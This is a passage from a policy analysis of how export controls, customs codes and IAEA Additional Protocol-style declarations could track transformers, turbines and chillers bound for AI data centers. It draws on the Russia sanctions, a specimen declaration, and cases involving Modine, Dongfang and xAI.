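After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of transformers, turbines, chillers and thousands of other ordinary goods to Russia. The aim was to weaken Russian industry as a whole, so their lists did not have to separate harmful transformers from harmless ones. A list aimed at AI data centers would have to make that distinction, and no existing list of industrial goods shows how to do it for power equipment.

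### Listing by customs code

Goods that cross a border carry a Harmonized System code, whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. In March 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used these codes to list industrial goods that need a license for shipment to Russia, in Supplement No. 4 to part 746 of its regulations. BIS explained that the new rule, unlike a catch-all control, had no "knowledge" requirement. A listed transformer therefore needs a license whatever its Russian buyer plans to do with it.

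The Bureau of Industry and Security added power equipment to the list in stages. The first large expansion was *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russian Industry Sectors Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022). Two rules, both titled *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus*, followed in 2023 and 2024.

| Rule | Codes added | Power and cooling equipment | Extra license applications BIS expected each year |
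|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 205 | Dry-type transformers, generating sets driven by gas turbines, circuit breakers for 72,500 volts or more | 670 |
| May 2023 | 1,224, completing three chapters of the customs schedule | Liquid-filled transformers of every size, and any turbines, chillers and pumps not already listed | 125 |
| June 2024 | 522, completing 18 more chapters | Nothing new, since the 2023 rule had covered these machines | 5 |

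The United States took about 15 months to list the liquid-filled transformers used in large substations. The codes for gas turbines also appear on a separate list of "luxury goods", along with those for toasters and washing machines.

BIS reviews most applications under a policy of denial, with exceptions for health, safety and humanitarian needs. The forecasts in the last column probably shrink because exporters had little trade left to seek licenses for, and the figures don't measure what Russia went without.

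Listing whole chapters made the rules easier to follow. Mondaq's *Everything but the Kitchen Sink* notes that exporters no longer had to work out whether the size or power of a piece of ventilation equipment made it subject to control. The change also kept sellers from evading the rules by reclassifying an item under a similar code that needed no license, which BIS gave as a reason for the 2024 expansion. For example, customs officers may classify a chiller as an air-conditioning machine or as refrigerating equipment, depending on its design, and both codes are now on the list.

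Two details of the Russian rules would matter for large transformers. First, when the May 2022 rule took effect, it let through only goods already on their way to the port, so a finished unit still at the factory needed a license even if its buyer had ordered it two years earlier. Second, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 746*, which covers oil and gas equipment, includes specially designed parts whatever their customs code, so a buyer can't avoid it by importing a machine in pieces. It exempts small items such as screws, insulators and bushings. On a machine tool a bushing is a small sleeve, but on a large transformer it is an insulated column, sometimes taller than a person, that carries high-voltage current through the tank wall. A regulator who copied the exemption unchanged could exempt one of the scarcer parts of a transformer.

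### The EU lists and the re-export clause

The EU's restrictions are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which dates from the annexation of Crimea and has grown with each round of sanctions. Its general industrial list, Annex XXIII, uses the EU's version of the same customs codes. BIS said it added the May 2022 codes to match the EU's controls more closely, so the EU list probably covered much the same electrical equipment by then. According to Respectus' *Donetsk / Luhansk*, a separate regulation for the occupied Donetsk and Luhansk regions covers air-conditioning and refrigerating machines by their broad four-digit headings.

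The EU and the United States also recognize each other's controls. The United States applies its Russia rules to some foreign-made goods but exempts exports from countries with substantially similar restrictions. *Regulation 2023/427* (Council of the European Union, 2023) extended the EU's own list of such partners.

Goods sold to a country outside the EU can be resold to Russia, so in December 2023 the EU added Article 12g to its Russia sanctions. It requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, except in sales to listed partner countries. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) says many companies already used such clauses voluntarily. New contracts have needed one since March 20, 2024, according to Fieldfisher's *No re-export to Russia clause*, while contracts from before December 19, 2023 had until December 20,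 2024, according to Baker Tilly.

The Commission's model clause, reproduced in National Law Review's *EUxterritoriality*, forbids the buyer from reselling the goods to Russia directly or indirectly. The buyer must also do its best to stop companies further down the chain from defeating the ban. The Commission expects the contract to let the exporter cancel and to impose a penalty large enough to deter the buyer. The exporter must tell its national authority when it learns of a breach.

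The contract for the Crimean turbines had a promise of this kind, but a sister company bought the machines on terms that did not include it. The model clause is better because it requires the buyer to monitor later owners and the exporter to report a breach, though it still depends on someone noticing the breach.

Article 12g wouldn't apply to a transformer today. It covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and a "common high priority" list of about 50 codes, mostly for chips, electronics, bearings and machine tools that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons or that Russia needs to make them. Its wording could still be a useful model. A contract for three 60 MVA transformers could forbid their use at an unregistered AI data center, require the buyer to include the same ban in any resale, and require the maker to report a breach. Such a clause would suit transformers better than chips, because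 transformers are much harder to move unnoticed.

### What happened to the trade

Direct EU goods exports to Russia fell by nearly two-thirds, from about €89 billion in 2021 to about €31 billion in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Some of that fall is due to companies that left Russia voluntarily rather than to the lists of restricted goods.

Some of the goods reached Russia through other countries. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, a small country in a customs union with Russia, rose from under €0.3 billion in 2021 to about €2.7 billion in 2023. Even if all of the increase went on to Russia, it would replace only about 5 percent of the fall in direct exports. Goods also passed through Kazakhstan, Armenia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so the total rerouted was larger than the amount sent through Kyrgyzstan alone.

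A rise in exports to Kyrgyzstan doesn't by itself prove evasion, since local demand may have grown. In 2023, economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development compared exports of sanctioned products to the Caucasus and Central Asia with exports of other products to the same countries. Exports of the sanctioned products rose more, which is hard to explain by local demand alone.

The sanctions look less effective when measured by what reached Russia. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics found from Russian customs records that imports of the high-priority military goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level, because Russia bought from new countries and through intermediaries. Customs values can hide a larger fall in quantity, though, if buyers are paying higher prices.

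In 2025, researchers at the Bank of Finland found in Chinese export data that the prices of controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by about 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9 percent for the same goods sold elsewhere. China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 percent in value while the quantity fell 13 percent, so the price roughly doubled. Export controls can therefore raise prices as a tax would, even when they fail to stop the trade.

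No comparable study of large transformers or turbines seems to exist, and the figures for chips and bearings are a poor guide to them. A trader can send a box of chips through three countries in a week, while rerouting a 60 MVA transformer should be harder. But a Russian buyer has less need to reroute one, because Chinese factories make transformers of every size.

Russia had few good substitutes for large gas turbines. In October 2022, an Iranian official said Iran would supply it with 40, but there is little public evidence that they arrived.

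A price increase would barely slow an AI developer. If transformers and other substation equipment for the 100 MW site cost $20 million to $30 million, an 87 percent markup would add $17 million to $26 million, while the chips would cost well over $1 billion. A delay of several years would hurt the developer more, and controls on turbines are more likely to cause one.

### Why the multilateral regimes have not followed

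The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international forum for export controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It began in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, most EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Russia. China is not a member.

To add an item, a member proposes a technical description. Experts from the member governments argue over the wording in Vienna during the year, and the plenary meeting, normally in December, adopts it only if nobody objects. Each member then has to change its own law, and still decides which licenses to grant. Russia can block any proposal, and Western governments have complained since 2022 that it does so.

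Even without Russia, a transformer would be a weak candidate. Under Wassenaar's criteria, a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also have to consider:

- Whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement. They can, mainly from China.
- Whether governments can control its export effectively. For large transformers they probably could, since the units are few and conspicuous.
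- Whether experts can write a clear and objective specification. They can specify the size easily, but not the customer.
- Whether another regime already controls the item. None does.

Wassenaar lists some gas turbines, and the entry shows how narrow a successful specification can be. It covers marine turbines of at least 24,245 kW that also meet a limit on fuel consumption. It includes industrial turbines and converted aircraft engines only if they are adapted for ships. The 30 to 60 MW aircraft-derived turbines that GE Vernova sells to data centers may be closely related to the listed ones, but the entry doesn't cover land-based power plants.

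Governments can restrict exports without going through a blocked regime such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS did this in September 2024, when it put export controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment and waived the license requirement for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. The EU added similar items to its common control list a year later. Unlike transformers, these were scarce technologies that a few allied countries dominated.

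### Listing by technical parameter

Two other regimes have successfully listed ordinary-looking industrial equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include Russia and China, controls frequency changers, which vary the speed of electric motors and are common in factories. Its entry covers only those that deliver at least 40 volt-amperes at 600 hertz or more, on several phases, and hold the frequency to better than 0.2 percent. Uranium enrichment centrifuges must spin extremely fast at a steady speed, while most factory motors run far below 600 hertz.

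The Australia Group, whose 43 members do not include Russia or China, works against chemical and biological weapons. It lists chemical reactors of more than 100 and less than 20,000 liters if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of glass, titanium, tantalum, high-nickel alloys or similar materials, and certain leak-resistant pumps above 0.6 cubic meters an hour if they use comparable materials. Somebody making nerve agents needs equipment that resists corrosion and doesn't leak, and would have real trouble with the chemistry using ordinary steel. Drug and pesticide makers need the listed equipment too, so licensing officers have to separate many honest buyers from weapons makers.

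A parameter for AI sites would also need to put anyone who avoided it at a serious disadvantage. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Draft parameter | What else it would cover | How a buyer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformer of 50 MVA or more, stepping at least 100,000 volts down to between 10,000 and 35,000 | Ordinary utility and factory substations | Order 25 MVA units |
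| Transformer built for a load that can jump by half its rating within a second | Units for electric arc furnaces in steel mills | Smooth the load with batteries and order a standard unit |
| Chiller of 1,000 tons or more designed to supply water at 18°C or warmer | Some factory process cooling | Buy a standard chiller for colder water and pay more for electricity, or use dry coolers |
| Coolant distribution unit that moves 1 MW of heat or more | Scientific supercomputers | Build one from ordinary pumps, filters and heat exchangers |
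| Converter of 1 MW or more that turns medium-voltage supply into about 800 volts of direct current | Charging stations for electric trucks | Keep the older alternating-current design |

The transformer parameters fail most clearly, because a town with the same demand needs the same units. Makers also usually give a large transformer several ratings, depending on how many of its fans are running. One unit might be rated at 36, 48 and 60 MVA, so the rule would have to specify the highest. Customs codes already sort transformers by size. According to Open Gov, the US tariff has a line for liquid-filled units from 10,000 to 59,999 kVA. A 60 MVA unit falls just above that band, and a buyer could get inside it by ordering a 59 MVA unit.

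The chiller parameter is a slightly better indicator of what the equipment is for. Office buildings need water at about 7°C to take moisture out of the air, whereas liquid-cooled chips tolerate much warmer water, so a warm-water chiller of that size is probably for computers or a factory. But the buyer can run an ordinary chiller at a warmer setting, within limits.

The last two rows come closest to separating AI sites from other buildings, and the converter may become a better marker because Nvidia plans to move its racks to 800-volt direct current from 2027. Both items, however, reach the site late, and the equipment that gives early warning looks the same for every customer. Coolant distribution units go in near the end of construction, when a large project is usually public anyway.

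### A list agreed by a few countries

Since no technical parameter separates equipment for AI data centers from equipment for other uses, a small coalition would have to list equipment by size and rely on licensing officers to ask about the end use. The case for trying this rests on gas turbines, because three companies in the United States, Germany and Japan make most of the large ones. Their governments could control much of the supply without Russia's consent. A buyer refused a license might have to rejoin the queue for a turbine. Applicants would also have to give the governments a site address and an end user before delivery. The governments could exempt sites on an AI register, so that only unregistered buyers would have to explain their purchases.

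Partner governments have already aligned their lists of restricted equipment, but they did so for Russia, a country at war, where refusing nearly every buyer was acceptable. Nearly every buyer of equipment for AI sites would be legitimate. A shared export list would also miss sites inside the coalition, where much of the world's AI computing is.

Buyers could also switch to equipment outside the list. A control on turbines above 30 MW would leave out 5 MW gas engines, and twenty of those would supply the 100 MW site, not counting spares. Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would also cover equipment used by pipelines, refineries and hospitals.

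China could also retaliate against a coalition that restricted turbines for Chinese data centers. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for yttrium, a metal that turbine makers use in heat-resistant blade coatings. By withholding those licenses, it could slow the coalition's turbine production.

The objections seem decisive for transformers and chillers, because China can replace what the coalition withholds. A coalition list is defensible for large turbines if it exempts registered sites, applies only to a few destinations where the governments already suspect hidden computing, and uses the same size limit in all three countries. It would then mainly give the governments early information about a small number of foreign power plants.

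## Export declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a model

The restrictions on trade with Russia work through national governments, which share what they learn only when they choose to. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need governments to share information on a schedule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, already runs such a scheme for nuclear equipment.

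The scheme is part of the Additional Protocol, a supplement to states' inspection agreements with the IAEA. Governments drew it up after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons partly at sites it had never declared. Each state's protocol follows a standard text, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), also known by its document number, INFCIRC/540.

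### How the declarations work

Under Article 2.a.(ix), a government declares every export of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II. It gives the identity and quantity of the goods, their intended place of use in the receiving country, and the export date. The declaration is due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The receiving government doesn't have to declare the import, but it must confirm the details within 60 days if the agency asks about a particular shipment.

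The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample forms from an invented country, Ruritania. One entry covers three lasers and gives their serial numbers, the manufacturer's address, and the name and address of the company that will use them. A government with no exports to report still sends the form, marked "Nothing to declare".

Governments have to get the facts for their export declarations from companies. American exporters use one form to report a shipment and importers use another to confirm one, according to the US handbook *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*. Countries joining a treaty on transformer exports would likewise first need to require their companies to report shipments.

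Inspectors then check the declarations in several steps:

1. The agency compares each export with the receiving country's declared nuclear program. Control rods for a known reactor are unremarkable, but rods for a country with no reactor are not.
2. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the receiving government to confirm the import. The government gives the date of arrival and the location, or answers "not received".
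3. The agency must let the government explain any inconsistency before drawing a conclusion, and normally before asking for a visit.
4. Inspectors can visit a location that the government named in its confirmation, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. They can look around, take samples and read production and shipping records.
5. If the agency still has serious doubts, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

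The fourth step depends on the government's answer, since a government that replies "not received" hasn't named a place to visit. The agency can then pick a location itself, but inspectors must start with environmental samples such as dust or soil. They may look around only if the samples don't settle the question. This works for uranium because laboratories can detect tiny traces of it. A data center leaves no such traces, so an AI agreement would need a stronger right of entry or a substitute test, such as measuring heat or power use from outside.

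### The record so far

About 140 states have a protocol in force, and so does Euratom, the EU's nuclear body. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria have long been without one. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, may choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. The United States accepted nearly all of them but kept a national security exemption, while China agreed mainly to report on its dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted only provisions on certain information, inspectors and communications, according to a draft in IAEA (2009). This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the countries with the most computing power would probably demand similar freedom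 to choose.

Few countries make Annex II equipment, so most quarterly forms presumably list no exports. The IAEA doesn't appear to publish how many export declarations arrive late or empty. An empty form still has some value, because a government that sends one and is later caught having exported equipment that quarter has broken a specific promise.

Matching two governments' records is also difficult. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons compares import and export declarations for certain industrial chemicals, and for years the figures disagreed for most transfers, usually for innocent reasons such as different rules for counting mixtures. An AI agency that investigated every mismatch between transformer records would spend most of its time on clerical errors.

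The scheme also misses transfers outside the protocol. In October 2003, officials stopped the ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya and found parts for uranium centrifuges. A Malaysian company had made them for the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor Libya had a protocol in force. Even if both had, the exporting government could not have declared a sale it didn't know about.

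After investigators exposed Khan's network, the agency set up a small unit to analyze nuclear trade and a voluntary program for information from companies. Companies can report suspicious enquiries through their governments, including ones they turned down. These reports can warn the agency earlier than export declarations, which don't include refused orders. Under an AI agreement, a turbine maker could similarly report a buyer who refused to name a site. But the IAEA can't demand this information, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

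### Ordinary goods and domestic sales

Most Annex II entries cover items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as pressure vessels and control rods. The entry for reactors covers the equipment in or attached to the vessel and the parts that handle its main coolant, so the list does not include a nuclear power station's transformers and steam turbines.

Graphite, which steelmakers and many other industries use, is the entry closest to an ordinary product. A government must report exports of graphite above a set purity and density once they exceed 30 metric tons to one country in 12 months, but it decides for itself whether the graphite is for a reactor. In the IAEA's sample forms, a 21-ton shipment is below the limit by itself but counts because it follows a 34-ton shipment to the same customer. A transformer rule could add up shipments to each buyer and address in the same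 way, though it would have the same weakness, that the exporting government judges the end use.

A UN scheme for Iraq came closer to covering ordinary goods. In 1996 the Security Council set up a system to monitor Iraq's trade in dual-use items. Both Iraq and the exporting governments had to notify the inspectors, who could then check the goods in Iraq. But the Council imposed it on one defeated country under sanctions, and the inspectors left in 1998.

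Nuclear inspectors can also spot an unusual export because most states have already declared their nuclear material and the places that use it. An AI agency would first need a register of sites or chips, as the draft treaties propose. Without one, it would have nothing to check an entry for a data center's transformers against.

The largest gap is domestic sales, which export declarations don't cover. The gap would be wider for the EU if an AI agreement copied the protocol for the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement* (1999). That protocol counts only exports "out of the Community", so a German transformer sent to an Irish data center would go unreported.

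Inspectors relying on export declarations alone would also learn far more about sites in the United States than in China, the two countries that matter most. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, so other governments' declarations would cover most of its market, while China can make its own. That imbalance would give the US government a good reason to refuse.

The protocol requires governments to declare where companies in their country manufacture certain nuclear equipment and on what scale. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to transformers. Inspectors would add a country's imports to its factory output and subtract its exports to estimate how many units stayed there. But this estimate would be too imprecise to reveal a single site. For a country that obtains 750 large units a year, as American buyers did in 2019, an error of 1 percent is seven or eight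 transformers, enough for two sites like the 100 MW example. Each government would therefore have to declare domestic deliveries by address, and inspectors would need to check factory records to confirm that the list was complete.

### A specimen declaration

Suppose a developer orders the 100 MW site's three transformers in January 2027 from a factory in another country, State A, and they ship in July 2029. The chillers also come from State A. Its declaration for that quarter might look like this, with an invented buyer and illustrative size limits. The nuclear form does not include the last column.

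| Listed item | Identity | Quantity | Location of intended use | Export date | Buyer of record and declared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of 50 MVA or more | 60 MVA, 138,000 to 34,500 volts; maker's name; serial numbers T-1041 to T-1043 | 3 | Plot 7, Harbor Road, Northport, State B | July 2, 2029 | Northport Construction; "industrial cooling plant" |
| Chiller of 1,000 tons or more | 2,000 tons, water-cooled; maker's name; serial numbers C-220 to C-231 | 12 | Same address | September 10, 2029 | Eastern Mechanical; "industrial cooling plant" |

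An inspector could estimate the size of the site. Two of the transformers can supply about 114 MW, and all three about 171 MW. The chillers can remove about 84 MW of heat, or between half and three-quarters of that power. This ratio is more informative than either order alone, because a smelter or an ordinary town wouldn't need so much chilled water. That leaves a data center, a chip factory or a few other possibilities. The two orders have different buyers of record, so the inspector would connect them only through the address.

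If the chillers came from another country, they would appear in that country's declaration. Only an agency that received both declarations could combine them, which is the main advantage of an international body over separate national registers.

Like the supplier's own records, the declaration wouldn't show whether the building held AI chips. It also wouldn't show whether the equipment had stayed at Plot 7 or whether the site ever opened.

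State A's declaration would be due by November 29, 2029. If State B's register showed no data center at that address, the agency could ask State B about it. If the agency sent its question on December 31, State B would have until March 1, 2030 to answer, eight months after the transformers left the factory. The site might not be running by then, but more than three years would have passed since the order.

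A rule based on Article 2.a.(x) would give earlier warning. That article requires governments to declare their approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. In an AI agreement, governments could list firm orders for large transformers and turbines each year, with expected delivery dates. Many entries would change before delivery, so the quarterly declarations would still be needed to confirm them.

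### Keeping the buyer's secrets from other governments

The secrecy laws that protect reports to a national regulator don't bind foreign governments or the staff of an international agency. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own spying. China would presumably remember this in any negotiation.

The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a strict secrecy system, with rules for staff and procedures for suspected leaks. A government can reject an individual inspector within three months. It can also ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. These protections would not hide a site from the exporting country's government, which could get the address from the manufacturer.

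Three further measures would limit what everyone else learned:

- Governments could report ranges by province, much as a domestic register could start with counties. State A might declare 150 to 300 MVA of transformers for Northport's province. The drawback is that an undeclared 100 MW site could hide behind a large declared project nearby.
- Governments could delay the details. State A would send the agency a short digital fingerprint of the full record now and the record itself a year later. Any change in the record would change the fingerprint, so State A couldn't rewrite it in the meantime. It would have to add a long random number to the record first, or someone could test likely addresses until one gave the same fingerprint. The delay protects commercial plans but gives up much of the early warning.
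- Governments could match encrypted records, so that each side learned little beyond the mismatches.

To match the lists, State A could convert each exported unit's serial number into a large number *h* and raise it to a secret power *a*. State B would raise each result to its own secret power *b* and return it. State B would also raise the numbers for all the units on its register to the power *b* and send them to State A, which would raise them to the power *a*. A unit on both lists would give the same final number, because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime, so neither side can feasibly recover the other's secret power. State A would learn which of its exports are missing from the register but couldn't read the rest of it.

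Serial numbers are easy to guess, so State A could add guessed numbers to its list to find out which other units State B had registered. Factories could prevent this by giving each unit a long random code. A lie that appears in both records is a harder problem. If the buyer told the factory that the transformers were for a cooling plant and State B registered them that way, the records would match. Encryption protects honest governments' secrets but doesn't reveal this kind of lie, so inspectors still need to visit some of the sites whose records match.

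### Where the talks between governments stand

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After the summit, the two governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

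Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The public accounts don't mention equipment orders, a register of data centers or an inspection body.

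Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

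Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA looks unlikely. At the November 20 briefing, he said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad. If he enforced that, more of their data centers would be in the United States, where export declarations from American factories couldn't reveal them.

The incident channel is more modest than an exchange of equipment data, but it faces some of the same problems. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected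 sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times.

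## Hidden buyers, rented turbines and second-hand equipment

The specimen declaration listed two contractors as the buyers of record, and neither would have used the computers at Northport. Real orders for data center equipment also often list a buyer that won't use the computers, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer may want to hide its plans from competitors, a contractor may buy for its client, or a rental firm may own the equipment. Orders involving Modine, Dongfang and xAI illustrate which names a reporting duty would collect.

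### Modine's unnamed customer

In May 2026 the American cooling manufacturer Modine agreed to reserve factory capacity for a single data center customer, which it did not name. Modine (2026) valued the agreement at more than $4 billion for 2027 through 2029 and said the customer had paid $165 million up front.

Patel and Ahn, reporters at Hunterbrook Media, concluded that the buyer was Google. After asking a large language model basic questions about Modine's customers, they found what appears to be the company's internal planning database on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone could open it without a password. One project in the files consists of 3,512 chillers of 3 MW each for Google, at $1.2 million apiece. The $4.21 billion total and the first delivery date, January 2027, both fit the announcement. The project's code name begins with "gCUB", Google's abbreviation for the modular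 cooling plants on its campuses.

When the article appeared, Hunterbrook's affiliate Hunterbrook Capital owned Modine shares and had shorted a basket of comparable securities, so it stood to gain if Modine outperformed them. Modine and Google did not answer the reporters' questions. The identification is still probably right, because the match in price and date would be hard to explain otherwise.

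Modine knew who had paid it $165 million, so a duty to report the agreement would have immediately given the government the customer's name, but little else. Modine takes the orders themselves only four to six months before delivery, and the customer doesn't have to buy the full amount. The files already listed about $500 million of the $4.2 billion as lost. Reports of individual orders would be more accurate and could include addresses, but the government would get them only months before the chillers were delivered.

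According to the files, Google's first site under the agreement will get 38 of the chillers, which together can remove 114 MW of heat, more than the 100 MW example would produce. But each chiller is rated at about 853 tons of refrigeration, so a rule covering chillers of 1,000 tons or more would miss all 3,512. To cover them, a rule would have to count the capacity of the whole order.

The episode also weakens the objection that a government register could leak, because suppliers already hold the same information and don't always protect it. Modine's files apparently included prices, profit margins and site codes for more than a dozen customers.

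### Thirty Chinese turbines for Canada

Dongfang Turbine, a subsidiary of the Chinese state-owned Dongfang Electric, agreed in October 2026 to supply 30 gas turbines for data centers in Canada. The buyer, Eco DC Solutions (2026), says they will provide more than 2.1 GW when combined with steam turbines that use their exhaust heat, enough for about 21 sites of 100 MW. Eco DC had ordered 10 units earlier in the year.

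Eco DC's announcement describes something closer to an importer than to a data center developer, which is what press reports call it. The company will bring in the turbines, connect them to the other equipment, get them certified and start them up for data center projects across Canada. The announcement doesn't name a site or anyone who will use the computing, and Eco DC may not have found all of its customers yet. Its parent company, Adag Group, probably knows many of the likely ones, since it says it is working on more than 3 GW of data centers in North America and Europe (Adag Group, 2026).

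If Dongfang had to report the order, the report would identify a company in Montreal and little more. Canada would learn where the turbines were going only if Eco DC also had to report each turbine it passed on. The finished units will carry Eco DC's nameplate, which makes tracing harder because an inspector would see the importer's name instead of the factory's. A rule could require the original serial number to stay on the machine.

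The American measures discussed earlier would do little here, because the 2026 grid order concerns the US power system and US export rules generally don't cover a Chinese turbine shipped to Canada.

### The turbines that power xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now owned by SpaceX, opened its first large data center, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. It ran the site partly on gas turbines to avoid waiting for a larger grid connection. It worked with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that leases out turbines, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). xAI put the power plant for its second site, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

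The turbine counts come from different parties and don't all cover the same site. The first allegation appears in Semafor's *NAACP plans to sue Musk's AI company over Memphis facility pollution* (2025). The figures for the Southaven lawsuit come from The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. The July 2026 count comes from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

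| Date | Site | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Memphis | At least 35 | Alleged by the NAACP, a civil rights group |
| July 2025 | Memphis | Up to 15 | Permit from the county health department |
| April 2026 | Southaven | At least 27, totaling at least 495 MW | Alleged in the NAACP's lawsuit |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 59 | Press report |

xAI said in 2025 that its Memphis units were temporary and complied with the law. Environmental lawyers appealed against the county's permit. In Mississippi, the state regulator had written in July 2025 that it understood the Southaven turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

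The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech that April for running the plant without air permits. In May it asked the court to shut the turbines down, saying that xAI was still adding more (Lotshaw, 2026, *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines*). The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed because the data center supports military operations. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19 and rejected xAI's own motion on October 30, holding that the turbines were not mobile sources. At that point she had not decided whether to shut them down. xAI had promised in August to replace the unpermitted units with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

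If a reporting duty exempted mobile or temporary equipment, including equipment on trailers, a company could power a large AI site for a year or more without anyone reporting it. A safer rule would define the duty by how much power a site receives and for how long.

Another difficulty is that the paperwork may not name the company using the turbines. Solaris owns part of its turbine business through a joint venture called Stateline. Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2025) lists CTC Property LLC, which appears to be an xAI affiliate, as the owner of the other 49.9 percent. A supplier's file could therefore contain Solaris, Stateline, CTC Property or MZX Tech without mentioning xAI. This mattered little here because xAI publicized its data centers and the neighbors complained about the turbines.

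### Who knows whose computers the site will power

A single project can involve several of these companies. The contractor Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) buys steam turbines from Siemens Energy for a 1.2 GW power project, according to BIC Magazine's *B&W secures 1 GW of Siemens Energy turbines*. The project belongs to Base Electron, an independent power producer that will supply campuses run by the data center company Applied Digital. Applied Digital may then lease the buildings to someone else. Siemens Energy is three steps from Applied Digital and possibly four from the company whose models run there.

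| Party | Example | What it usually knows about the computing user |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | A power company building a substation | Who applied for the connection, which may not be the tenant |
| Developer | Crusoe, in Abilene, Texas | The tenant, once there is a lease |
| Special-purpose company, formed for one project to keep its debts separate | MZX Tech | Whatever its parent knows, though its name tells outsiders nothing |
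| EPC contractor | B&W | Its own client, often a power producer |
| Lessor | Solaris | The customer that signs the lease, and the exact site |
| Importer | Eco DC Solutions | Sometimes nobody yet, because it buys before it has a project |

The end user may still be undecided when construction starts. A local campaigner told Tom's Hardware (*Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over alleged unpermitted gas turbines*, 2026) that the developer DataOne was already building at a site in Vineland, New Jersey, when the cloud company Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with computing from it. The site now has 62 gas turbines. Residents learned that it was a data center only after the deal became public.

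### A duty to look through the buyer of record

A reporting law could require each party to identify the next one. It might work like this:

1. The maker reports the buyer of record, the rating and the address, and asks whether the buyer is acting for someone else.
2. A buyer acting for someone else names that party to the regulator, along with anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it.
3. A buyer with no customer yet declares the equipment as stock, and files its own report when it sells, leases or installs it.
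4. The owner of the site names the main computing customers once they sign, and reports any change.

US banks generally have to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account. In the xAI case, CTC Property's stake in Stateline would meet that threshold but fall just short of the 50 percent the Treasury uses for sanctions. Even under the 25 percent test, the regulator would have to ask who owned CTC.

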